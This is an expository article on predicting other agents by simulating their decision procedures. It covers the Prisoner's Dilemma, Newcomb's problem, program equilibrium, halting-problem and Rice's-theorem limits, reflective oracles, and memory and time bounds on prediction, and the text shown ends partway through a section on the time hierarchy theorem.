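# Predicting other agents by simulating them, and the limits set by the halting problem

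## Why one agent would want to run another's decision procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. In many of its problems, the agent only has to weigh the odds of different outcomes. In others, the outcome depends on what a second agent does, and the second agent's choice depends on what it expects the first to do. Several well-known arguments about such cases assume that one agent can work out the other's choice from the other's decision procedure, the algorithm that turns what an agent knows into a choice. The most direct way to do this is simulation, which means running a program, or a faithful copy of it, step by step to find out what it does.

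Computability theory puts a limit on this kind of prediction. No single algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Writers disagree about how much this matters for agents who want to predict each other.

### Three problems that turn on prediction

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

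| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the payoffs alone, so other numbers would work too. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. Given that order, defection strictly dominates. Here it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. But it gives each player only 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

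The case for defecting holds the other player's move fixed while the first player compares options. In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued instead that if both players are fully rational, and each knows that the other is, they will reason alike and make the same move. On this argument, they should cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each only 1. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) restates the argument. It depends on whether a player may predict that the other will decide as it does.

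The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, in which a person's payoff depends on a prediction of their choice. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, describes a being that has, as far as anyone knows, never been wrong about people's choices. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the chooser would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. The being makes its prediction before the chooser decides. People who take one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000. People who take both reply that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so taking both yields an extra $1,000 either way. Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0 percent took both boxes and 31.2 percent took one.

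Nozick's being has a record of accurate predictions, but Nozick does not say how it makes them. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, supplied a method. To predict whether someone will take the thousand, one could put a replica of that person in a replica of the situation and watch what it does. Lewis calls simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, as long as its workings correspond to the original's in the respects that matter for the decision. Even a poor replica has some predictive power. The most readily available replica is usually another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner. Lewis concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player.

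He also showed that the problem arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose the prediction is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000*p* on average, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). The first sum is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the prizes differ by a factor of a thousand. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better only when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

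Both calculations treat the agent's own choice as evidence about the other's. Lewis rejected this reasoning. He would take both boxes, and would defect however closely the other prisoner resembled him, because nothing he did could change what the other had done. His claim that the two problems are the same is also disputed. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that it overlooks differences in what the agents know, while Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against a challenge from José Luis Bermúdez. Neither dispute affects the narrower point that one agent's decision can carry information about another's with no causal link between them.

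Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of the other. For example, two agents might live so far apart that no signal can pass between them. The first wants gardens but lives where stone is plentiful, and the second wants statues but lives where the soil is fertile. If each spends some effort on what the other wants, both do better by their own standards than if neither does. Each would do better still by receiving without giving, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with no contract, reputation or threat of retaliation to encourage cooperation. The first agent has a reason to build statues only if it expects the second to predict this and plant gardens as a result. It may also have to infer that a suitable partner exists.

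### Games between programs

Howard made the idea of predicting the other player precise by replacing human players with programs and giving each program the other's source code. He credits the idea to the economist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads. Preston McAfee had reached the same results in an unpublished 1984 paper, as Howard discovered when his own was about to go to print. Tennenholtz (2004) later gave the idea its current name in *Program Equilibrium*, motivated by the software agents that were beginning to bid and trade on behalf of their users.

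In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. If two players submit programs *A* and *B*, the first player's action is *A*(*B*), the output of *A* when given *B*'s source code, and the second player's is *B*(*A*). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs rather than actions, meaning that no player gains by switching to another program.

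Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz all describe essentially the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both submit it earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent defects and the switcher earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable in a game played once, which is impossible when players choose moves directly. Howard imagines a tournament between five copies of this program and five copies of one that always defects, in which every copy plays every other. On his payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each self-recogniser scores 13 and each defector 9. On the earlier payoffs, the scores would be 17 and 9.

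Tennenholtz proves more generally that, for any set of payoffs the players' strategies can produce, some program equilibrium yields it, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so reading source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

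A program that compares another program's text with its own needs access to its own text, but it cannot just store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on for ever. Tennenholtz solves this by building a name for "my program" into the programming language. Howard shows that a program can recognise its own text without this feature. He first writes his self-recogniser in plain English, as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the candidate text begins with the quoted words and that the rest is the same words in quotation marks, a test that only the recogniser itself passes. His BASIC version has eighteen lines of working code followed by eighteen lines of data that hold the text of the first eighteen. The program goes through the data twice, comparing it first with the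 opponent's working code and then with the opponent's data.

A program can be written to obtain its own source code, a trick programmers call quining. Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) generalizes this by showing that for any computation on a program's source code, there is a program that performs that computation on its own source code. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't prevent programs from reasoning about each other.

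A program that compares its opponent's text with its own may recognise only exact copies. As Howard notes, a few extra spaces in one line produce a different program, and the two versions then defect against each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) predicts that a population of such programs will end up in a war between incompatible cliques. The economist Mikio Nakayama proved that some programs can recognise similar programs as well as exact copies. Even so, a player cares about what the opponent will do, and the way the opponent's program is written is a poor guide to that.

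### The naive simulator

The obvious remedy is to run the opponent and see. A program that did this and then chose its own best reply would gain nothing, since the best reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect. Copying the forecast move works better, because it gives the opponent a reason to cooperate:

```
NaiveSimulator(opponent):
    move = run opponent on the text of NaiveSimulator
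    return move
```

The naive simulator cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so both earn 3, and defects against one that always defects, so both earn 1. It never earns 0. An opponent that knows it is facing the naive simulator can earn 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate. Howard describes a program that uses the same strategy on a fast computer and always has time to predict what a program on a slow computer will do. He observes that the slow program in effect faces Newcomb's problem, with the fast program as the predictor.

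Now let *A* and *B* both be naive simulators.

1. *A* starts, and runs *B* on the text of *A*.
2. The simulated *B* has only one thing to do before it can return a move, which is to run *A* on the text of *B*.
3. This second, simulated *A* must first run *B* on the text of *A*.
4. Step 2 comes round again, one level further down.

Each simulation waits for the one inside it to finish, so none ever returns a move. On a real machine, memory or time runs out before either player has chosen. Howard describes this infinite regress, as do LaVictoire and colleagues, and both turn to other methods because of it.

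The regress is a fault of two particular programs, though it is easily mistaken for the halting problem. The four steps above amount to a proof that these two programs never finish. Replacing either program with one that always cooperates ends the run immediately. A small repair also works, such as having each program occasionally skip the simulation and cooperate. The halting problem limits all programs, and no repair to any one of them removes it, because for every algorithm proposed to decide halting, the proof constructs a program on which that algorithm fails.

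Each difficulty can also occur without the other. Howard considers a rule that every program must answer within a fixed number of steps. The halting problem then disappears, since one can run any program for that many steps and see whether it has answered. Two naive simulators still fail, because neither has enough steps to run the other to completion. Tennenholtz instead uses a language without loops, in which every program halts. His programs can compare texts but cannot run one another.

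### Copies, strangers and mutual predictors

How hard it is to predict another agent depends a great deal on which agent it is. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself in an identical situation can know that their moves will match before it knows what the move will be. It doesn't have to run anything, because the same program with the same input gives the same output. If the inputs differ, identical programs can produce different moves. In the construction behind Tennenholtz's general theorem, all the players submit the same text but may still play different moves, because each player follows an instruction in the text to look up its own player number.

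Predicting a different agent takes more work. If the other agent's choice does not depend on a forecast of the predictor's choice, simulation works as long as the predictor has the agent's program, its input and enough time to finish the run. The halting problem matters when the other agent could be running any program, because some runs never end and no general test can distinguish them from runs that are merely slow.

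Prediction is also harder when the other agent is trying to predict the predictor, because the answer then depends partly on a choice the predictor has not yet made. Both players in a program game can be in this position, as can both parties to an acausal trade. Two naive simulators also predict each other, but because they are copies, they could avoid the problem by comparing their code first. A program that cooperates if the texts match and simulates only if they differ would cooperate with its copy immediately. But adding one blank space to the copy's code would make the comparison fail, and the two programs would again simulate each other without end.

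Those who think computability theory settles the question argue that no predictor can be right about every program, because a program can run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. Defenders of simulation answer that agents only need to predict the opponents they actually meet, and that programs can simulate each other successfully if they are built so that the chain of simulations ends. LaVictoire and colleagues propose that each program search for a proof of what the other will do, without running it. On the view that descends from Rapoport, an agent needs neither simulation nor proof if it knows the other is sufficiently like itself.

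## The argument that no program can predict every other program

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about what a computing machine will eventually do. The logician Martin Davis later named the best-known of these questions the halting problem. The usual proof that no algorithm can solve it applies to agents with almost no change, and that version can be stated without mentioning halting.

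### The contrarian program

Suppose someone offers a program called PREDICT. It reads the source code of any program, along with that program's input, and always finishes with the answer "cooperates" or "defects". Suppose also that it is right about every program that makes a choice. Anyone who has PREDICT can then write a contrarian program, which runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite:

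```
Contrarian(opponent):
    forecast = PREDICT(text of Contrarian, opponent)
    if forecast is "cooperates": return defect
    otherwise: return cooperate
```

Contrarian can obtain its own text by quining. The contradiction then takes four steps.

1. PREDICT always finishes, so Contrarian always makes a choice.
2. If PREDICT answers "cooperates", Contrarian defects.
3. If PREDICT answers "defects", Contrarian cooperates.
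4. In both cases PREDICT is wrong about a program that makes a choice, so PREDICT does not have the accuracy claimed for it.

The proof applies whether PREDICT simulates other programs, searches for proofs or uses statistics. Maimon (2018), in *Computational Theory of Biological Function I*, calls this a proof by "free-will" and uses the name SPITE for the program that does the opposite of what PREDICT predicts. He notes that SPITE is only slightly longer than the predictor inside it and takes only slightly longer to run.

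The same argument applies to the halting problem if the predictor instead forecasts whether a program stops, as in Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* (2018). The contrarian program loops forever if the predictor forecasts that it will stop, and stops if the predictor forecasts that it won't.

The argument depends on the assumption that PREDICT always finishes. A predictor of all programs can always answer or never be wrong, but it cannot do both. One that runs the other program and reports the result is never wrong, because it answers only after the other program has chosen. But when it is given the contrarian program built on it, it runs that program, which runs the predictor, and neither ever returns anything. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) reaches the same conclusion about its own version, in which the predictor must loop for ever on the agent that defies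 it.

A simulating predictor cannot reliably identify programs that will never answer by waiting a very long time, because no formula can compute a long enough wait for every program. The maximum running time of halting programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. The mathematician Tibor Radó asked a related question about how many 1s a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with *n* internal states can print on a blank tape before it stops. For one to four states, Svozil gives the answers 1, 4, 6 and 13. For eight states, the number is above 10⁴⁴.

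### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program returns for each input, counting "nothing" as a possible result, and not on how the program is written or how long it runs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

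For a fixed text of one's own program, another program has the property "this program cooperates with me" if it returns "cooperate" when it reads that text. A program that always cooperates has this property and one that always defects lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies, and no algorithm can sort all possible opponents into those that will cooperate and those that won't.

This case also has a short direct proof. For any program *P* and input *x*, we can write an opponent that ignores whom it is playing, runs *P* on *x*, discards the result and then cooperates. This opponent cooperates exactly when *P* halts on *x*, so a general test for cooperation would solve the halting problem.

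Rice's theorem does not cover "this program's text is identical to mine", because that depends on how the program is written. This is why the self-recognising programs of Howard and Tennenholtz can work. The theorem also does not cover "this program cooperates with me within a thousand steps", because that depends on running time.

### From programs to agents

Several writers have argued that the limit on programs is also a limit on predicting agents, or physical things in general. The physicist Svozil argues in *Physical Unknowables* that, because people can build computers, a physical system can carry out any computation. A method of forecasting every physical system would therefore forecast every computation and solve the halting problem. Svozil concludes that no such method exists, even for systems that follow deterministic laws. A computer could calculate each step of such a system from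 the one before, but no general method can answer every question about its whole future. The proof assumes that the system has unlimited memory and time.

Predictors often lack the other agent's source code and must infer its decision procedure from its past behaviour. Svozil reports a theorem of E. Mark Gold that for any algorithm that infers rules from behaviour, there is some computable rule it never identifies. The proof uses another contrarian, which simulates the algorithm and follows one rule until the algorithm settles on that rule, then switches to a different one.

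Nayakar and Srikanth apply the argument to human choice. An agent that hears and believes a prediction of what it will do can do something else. If the agent also hears a revised prediction that accounts for this reaction, it can act against that one too. They conclude that free will involves a process that no algorithm can compute and no machine could simulate, and that may lie outside physics.

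Nayakar and Srikanth's formal argument shows that every predictor gets some agent wrong, which is not enough to establish that the will is uncomputable. That would require a single agent that every predictor gets wrong, and the contrarian program is not one, since anyone with enough time can run it. Their second proof derives the result from the halting problem, using a machine that outputs 0 if a given program halts and 1 if it doesn't. No general method can build that machine, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Replacing the machine with the opponent that runs *P* on *x* before cooperating would repair the proof.

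Newcomb's problem has attracted a similar objection. On the forum LessWrong, where writers usually call the predictor Omega, a comment under *Newcomb's Problem* compares Omega to a program that solves the halting problem. If Omega could predict any agent, a chooser could simulate Omega and do whatever Omega predicts it won't do. The commenter concludes from this contradiction that Omega cannot be right in the way the story requires. *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes a chooser whose reasoning never settles. If it expects the opaque box to be empty, it decides to take only that box. An accurate predictor would then have filled the box, which makes the chooser want to take both. A commenter called Shmi replied that this misunderstands Newcomb's original set-up.

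The objection works against one version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is a program that must be right about every possible chooser, including choosers that can run the predictor. In Nozick's version, the predictor needs only a record of correct predictions about people, who cannot see the prediction before they choose. If the predictor can run the chooser to the end, its prediction will be correct and no contradiction arises. The story cannot consistently contain both a predictor that never fails and a chooser that can work out the prediction beforehand and always acts against it.

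A predictor with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs, could foresee what any ordinary program would do. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that it could not in general predict another machine with the same device. The contrarian program would consult the oracle too.

### One opponent at a time

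The theorem rules out a single program that predicts all others, but a correct predictor can still exist for each particular program. For example, one predictor could always answer "cooperates" and another could always answer "defects". For any program that makes a choice against a given opponent, one of the two is right. They are useless in practice because someone still has to find out which one to trust.

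Even the contrarian program is easy for other programs to predict. PREDICT always finishes, so Contrarian does too, and a second predictor can run it and see what it does. Someone can then write a contrarian program for the second predictor, a third predictor could predict that program, and so on without end.

Programmers often prove that particular programs will halt. The T2 Temporal Prover, for example, can prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always return. But for any fixed list of true axioms, some program runs forever and can't be proved to do so from those axioms. Otherwise, a predictor could run any program while searching through all the proofs from those axioms, and it would eventually either see the program halt or find a proof that it never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

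If an agent has to act by a deadline, whether it cooperates is decidable. This holds under Howard's rule of a fixed number of steps, or any other limit on deliberation, however generous. The rules only need to specify how to treat a program that has not answered in time, for example by counting it as having defected. Svozil accepts the point for finite computations, where a predictor would only have to simulate the system "long and fast enough", but he asks whether the answer would come soon enough to be useful.

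The argument from the halting problem is that some agents might never answer, and that no one could tell which ones. It has little bearing on people, firms and software agents, because they all make their choices in finite time. A player who is still thinking when the game ends has in effect made a choice.

### Contrarians that meet the deadline

The contrarian argument still works, because it doesn't depend on any program running forever. Suppose PREDICT takes 1,000 steps to produce a forecast and every agent has 1,500 steps in which to choose. The contrarian program runs PREDICT on its own text and does the opposite of the forecast within its 1,500 steps. Both programs are known to halt, but PREDICT is still wrong. Maimon derives a general version, in which no method that takes time *t* can predict every computation that takes time *t* + *C*, for a large enough constant *C*.

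The outcome changes if the predictor has more time than the agent. Suppose the agent must choose within 1,000 steps or count as having defected, and the predictor has 5,000 steps, which it uses to run the agent. The contrarian program starts to run the predictor but runs out of time, so it counts as having defected. The predictor runs the program for all 1,000 steps, gets no answer and correctly forecasts "defects". Whether an agent can defy its predictor therefore depends partly on how its time and memory compare with the predictor's.

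Besides enough time, the contrarian program needs to know how the predictor works or learn the forecast before it acts. An agent cannot deliberately contradict a predictor that keeps its method secret and seals its forecast, as the being in Newcomb's problem does. The agent must also have a reason to be contrary. Some agents may adopt contrariness as a strategy, but a chooser in Newcomb's problem has little to gain from making it impossible to predict that they will take one box.

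In some games, the payoffs give a program a reason to defy predictions, even if nobody designed it to do so. Fallenstein and colleagues use the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ, so the second does best by choosing whatever the first did not expect. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, each knows the other's code, and each predicts the other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. But the first foresees that and plays tails as well, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. The same contradiction arises if the first starts with tails.

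Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore, who considered games between machines that know each other's code. He concluded in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but not perfectly while also taking part in the game. This holds for Matching Pennies between deterministic players, but not for every game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who always choose the best reply to the move they predict will both defect, and each can predict this of the other without contradiction.

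### Predicting the odds

Game theorists normally solve Matching Pennies by letting the players randomise. If each plays heads with probability one half, neither can do better by changing strategy. A predictor can respond to the contrarian program in a similar way, by forecasting probabilities.

Suppose a predictor tosses coins and answers "cooperates" with probability *p*. The contrarian program runs it, with fresh coin tosses, and does the opposite, so it cooperates with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is one half, the predictor's answers have the same distribution as the contrarian program's behaviour. Svozil notes a similar way to avoid the contradiction in quantum computing, where the contrarian program can end in an even mixture of halting and not halting.

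Maimon proves a general version for any contrarian program that halts with probability 1 and uses the predictor only by running it, any number of times and on any input. For every such program, there is a random process whose answers match the program's behaviour exactly in distribution. The proof first shows that the contrarian program's probabilities depend continuously on the predictor's, because a small change in the predictor's probabilities produces only a small change in the program's. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged, and a predictor with those probabilities is consistent.

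But a consistent prediction may be useless as a guess. If the predictor answers "cooperates" with probability *p* and the contrarian program independently cooperates with probability 1 − *p*, the two agree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. One-boxing in Lewis's version of Newcomb's problem requires greater accuracy than this, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires even more.

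The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues that Newcomb's problem survives even if quantum mechanics makes choices random, because the predictor only has to calculate the probability of each choice. He also notes a possible objection, that a predictor could not learn the quantum state of someone's brain because the laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state. His point about probabilities holds for a chooser who takes one box with probability 0.99, say, because the predictor can then guess very reliably. But if the chooser tosses a fair coin, no guess based on the odds will be right more than half the time.

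Randomness doesn't produce a program that predicts all others either. The process in Maimon's first theorem may have probabilities that no program can generate. But if the predictor is a program that tosses coins and halts with probability 1, Maimon shows how to build a deterministic program that the predictor gets wrong with probability as close to one half as desired, or higher. This program runs the predictor on every possible string of coin tosses, counts how often each forecast comes up, and returns the choice forecast less often, so the predictor is right at most about half the time.

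So the contrarian argument applies even to a predictor that only has to do slightly better than chance. If Omega is a program, it cannot reach Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 against every possible chooser. Maimon's deterministic construction needs *N* × 2^*N* steps to defy a predictor that takes *N* steps, which is more than 10³² steps when *N* is only 100. But the simpler contrarian program, which tosses its own coins and runs the predictor once, limits the predictor's accuracy to one half and takes hardly longer than the predictor does.

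### Reflective oracles

Maimon's fixed point deals with one contrarian program at a time. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the idea to all programs at once, including programs that ask about each other. They define a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines which may consult the same device. Each question names a machine *M* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. For machines that halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

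- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrarian machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is below one half, the machine returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes, which would make *q* equal to 1. If *q* is above one half, the oracle must always answer no, which would make *q* equal to 0. Only *q* = ½ is consistent. The machine then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly at that threshold.

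To prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for every machine, Fallenstein and colleagues start with an arbitrary assignment that gives each question a probability of being answered yes and each machine a probability of returning 1. They revise the answer probabilities using the three rules, and each machine's probability using its next step. If that step is a fair coin toss, for example, the machine's new probability is the average of the probabilities for the two states it might enter. A reflective oracle corresponds to an assignment that is one of its own permitted revisions, and a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment exists. Kakutani's theorem is suitable because it covers assignments with more than one permitted revision, which occur because the rules allow any probability at the threshold.

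These oracles let agents reason about one another without running one another. Suppose an agent has two actions, 1 and 0, whose expected utilities *u*₁ and *u*₀ lie between 0 and 1. A machine that returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2 will return 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on whether this machine returns 1 more than half the time, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The agent makes only this one query, so it never starts the regress of simulations.

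In Matching Pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, the first player's machine returns 1 with the probability that the second player chooses heads, and the second player's machine returns 1 with the probability that the first chooses tails. If either player favoured heads or tails, the other would always play the best response, and the first would then have to change. The only consistent result is that both play heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. Where a game has several, the oracle that all the players share determines which one they play.

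In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. When the payoffs are divided by 5 to bring them between 0 and 1, the machine that compares defecting with cooperating returns 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the opponent does, so the oracle's answer to both players is to defect. Each player knows exactly what the other will do, yet they get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. These agents follow causal decision theory, which values an action only by what it causes, so neither gives any weight to the possibility that its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate.

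No program can do exactly what a reflective oracle does. If a coin-tossing program did, Maimon's construction would yield a deterministic program that computes which answer the coin-tossing program usually gives about it, then makes that answer false and halts. A reflective oracle must always be right about a deterministic program that halts, but the coin-tossing program would be wrong about this one about half the time or more.

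The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converges to the oracle's probabilities. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this result to machines with more than two possible outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and use it to solve a problem about learning.

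In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem of how players can learn to predict each other when each chooses the best response to its beliefs about the rest. A player who learns by updating probabilities will succeed if its initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others really use. But the best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set, and researchers had previously found only small sets that contain their own best responses. One such set, for an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consists of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. Using reflective oracles, Wyeth and colleagues construct a set that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also prove that some limit-computable strategies come arbitrarily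 close to best responses in any computable game, with a probability that approaches 1 as play continues, even if the players don't know the game's rules at the start.

Limit-computability is a weak guarantee for an agent that must act at a particular time. The halting problem is limit-computable, because a program can guess that another program never halts, keep running it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and the final guess is always right, but as long as the guess is "never halts", no general method can tell whether it is final. Similarly, approximations to a reflective oracle eventually become arbitrarily accurate, but an agent that stops after a million steps has no general way to know how large the remaining error is.

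## What two programs on one machine can know about each other

The proofs in the last section allow a program unlimited memory and time, but real computers have limited amounts of both. On a finite machine, a general test for halting exists, and the obstacle to predicting another program becomes the memory and time the prediction takes. This obstacle is easiest to see when two programs share one machine, because any memory or processor time that one uses is unavailable to the other.

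### Halting on a finite machine

A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* possible states, if *n* counts everything that affects its next step. If the machine is deterministic and nothing outside it interferes, it will repeat the same steps forever once it returns to an earlier state. Within 2^*n* steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, so a predictor can always find out whether it halts.

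One way to tell whether a program with *n* bits of memory will halt is to run a copy and count its steps. If it is still running after 2^*n* steps, it will never stop. The copy takes up *n* bits and the counter about *n* more. Another way is to run two copies, one twice as fast as the other. If the program is in a loop, the two copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time. This can take far fewer than 2^*n* steps, but the second copy takes up another *n* bits. Both methods need about twice as much memory as the program itself, so a program on the same machine as its predictor can fill at most a third of the memory.

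Time is a more serious problem. A program with only 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, and a computer that executes a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all at one state per step. In 1967, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky considered a machine with a million two-state parts, for which the number of possible states is about 300,000 digits long. He warned that arguments based only on a machine being finite may not mean much.

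Both methods also assume that the program runs undisturbed. If *B* can receive messages from *A*, a repeated state of *B* doesn't prove that *B* will loop forever, because the next message might take it out of the loop. To be certain, a predictor would have to track the state of everything that can affect *B*, including its own state if the predictor is *A*.

### Room for a copy

Suppose *A* uses *a* bits of memory while it runs, and *B* uses *b* bits. *A* can hold a full running copy of *B*, plus at least one bit of working memory of its own, only if *a* is greater than *b*. For *B* to do the same with *A*, *b* must be greater than *a*. These conditions can't both be true, so two programs can't each hold a full running copy of the other. If *A* uses 600 megabytes and *B* uses 400, *A* can hold a copy of *B* with 200 megabytes left over, but *B* can't hold a copy of *A*. Moving the programs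 to separate machines, or adding memory to both, doesn't remove the limit.

Compression does not solve this problem in general. *A* can store *B*'s state in compressed form, as long as *A*'s own state determines it. But if *A* must represent every possible state of *B*, and have at least two possible states of its own work for each one, it needs at least twice as many possible states as *B*. By the same reasoning, *B* needs at least twice as many as *A*, and both cannot be true when memory is finite. The exception is a pair of identical programs that run in step on identical inputs. Each program's state is already a copy of the other's, so neither needs extra memory.

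However, two programs can easily store each other's source code, because the limit applies only to running copies. A program a few lines long may fill gigabytes of memory when it runs.

A predictor may not need a full running copy either. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, considers Turing machines with several memory tapes. Such a machine may use memory proportional to *t* when it runs for *t* steps. Williams proves that another machine can always simulate it with memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). Ignoring constant factors, which the theorem does not specify, and using base-2 logarithms, this is about 4,500 cells for a million steps. The best earlier method, which John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant published in 1975, needs about 50,000. Williams's method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, so it can take far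 longer than the original program. A program with enough time can therefore sometimes predict one that uses more memory than it does.

### Lloyd's argument about deadlines

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) considers how long a prediction must take. He calls anything that makes yes-or-no decisions a "decider" and treats each decider as a program. Each has a deadline of *T* steps, which may depend on the lengths of its program and its problem. If a decider hasn't answered by the deadline, its answer counts as no. For instance, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight.

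As with the deadlines in the last section, a predictor with enough time can always find the answer. Lloyd asks whether any general method can find it within the same deadline. He adapts a construction that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

1. Number all the deciders and all the problems they might face. Draw up a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem, and enter 1 wherever the decision is yes and 0 wherever it is no.
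2. Suppose some general method can work out any entry in the table within the deadline.
3. Define a new decider, *g*. Given problem number *k*, it uses the method to work out what decider *k* decides about problem *k*, and then gives the opposite answer.
4. The method meets the deadline, so *g* does too. This makes *g* one of the deciders in the table, with a row and a number of its own.
5. Give *g* the problem with the same number as *g*. The table's entry for this case is whatever *g* decides, but *g* decides the opposite of the entry.

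This contradiction shows that no general method can always meet the deadline. The new decider is a contrarian program with a time limit. Strictly, the proof rules out only methods that finish at least a few steps before the deadline, because *g* takes slightly longer than the method it uses. Lloyd notes that Hartmanis and Stearns found a way to compute *g* in time proportional to *T*².

Lloyd then considers deciders that can read another decider's program and report what it would do. By the same construction, such a decider cannot answer every question about its own decisions within the deadline. He concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

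Some of Lloyd's conclusions go further than the proof. He writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must do, on average, at least as much computation as we do. The proof shows only that a general method must sometimes take longer than the decider. It doesn't establish an average, and a method that works for only one decider may be much faster. In Lloyd's own example, he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time and then always order the same dish, as his wife knew he would.

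### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns used their construction to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which says that some problems solvable within a given time cannot be solved in substantially less. The modern version concerns deterministic Turing machines with several tapes. Let *f*(*n*) be a time limit that depends on the length *n* of the input, and suppose some machine can count out exactly *f*(*n*) steps when given an input of that length. Then there is a yes-or-no problem for which both of the following are true, where the times are those for the hardest input of each length:

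- Some machine solves the problem in time proportional to *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*).
- No machine solves it in a time that becomes a vanishingly small fraction of *f*(*n*) as *n* grows.

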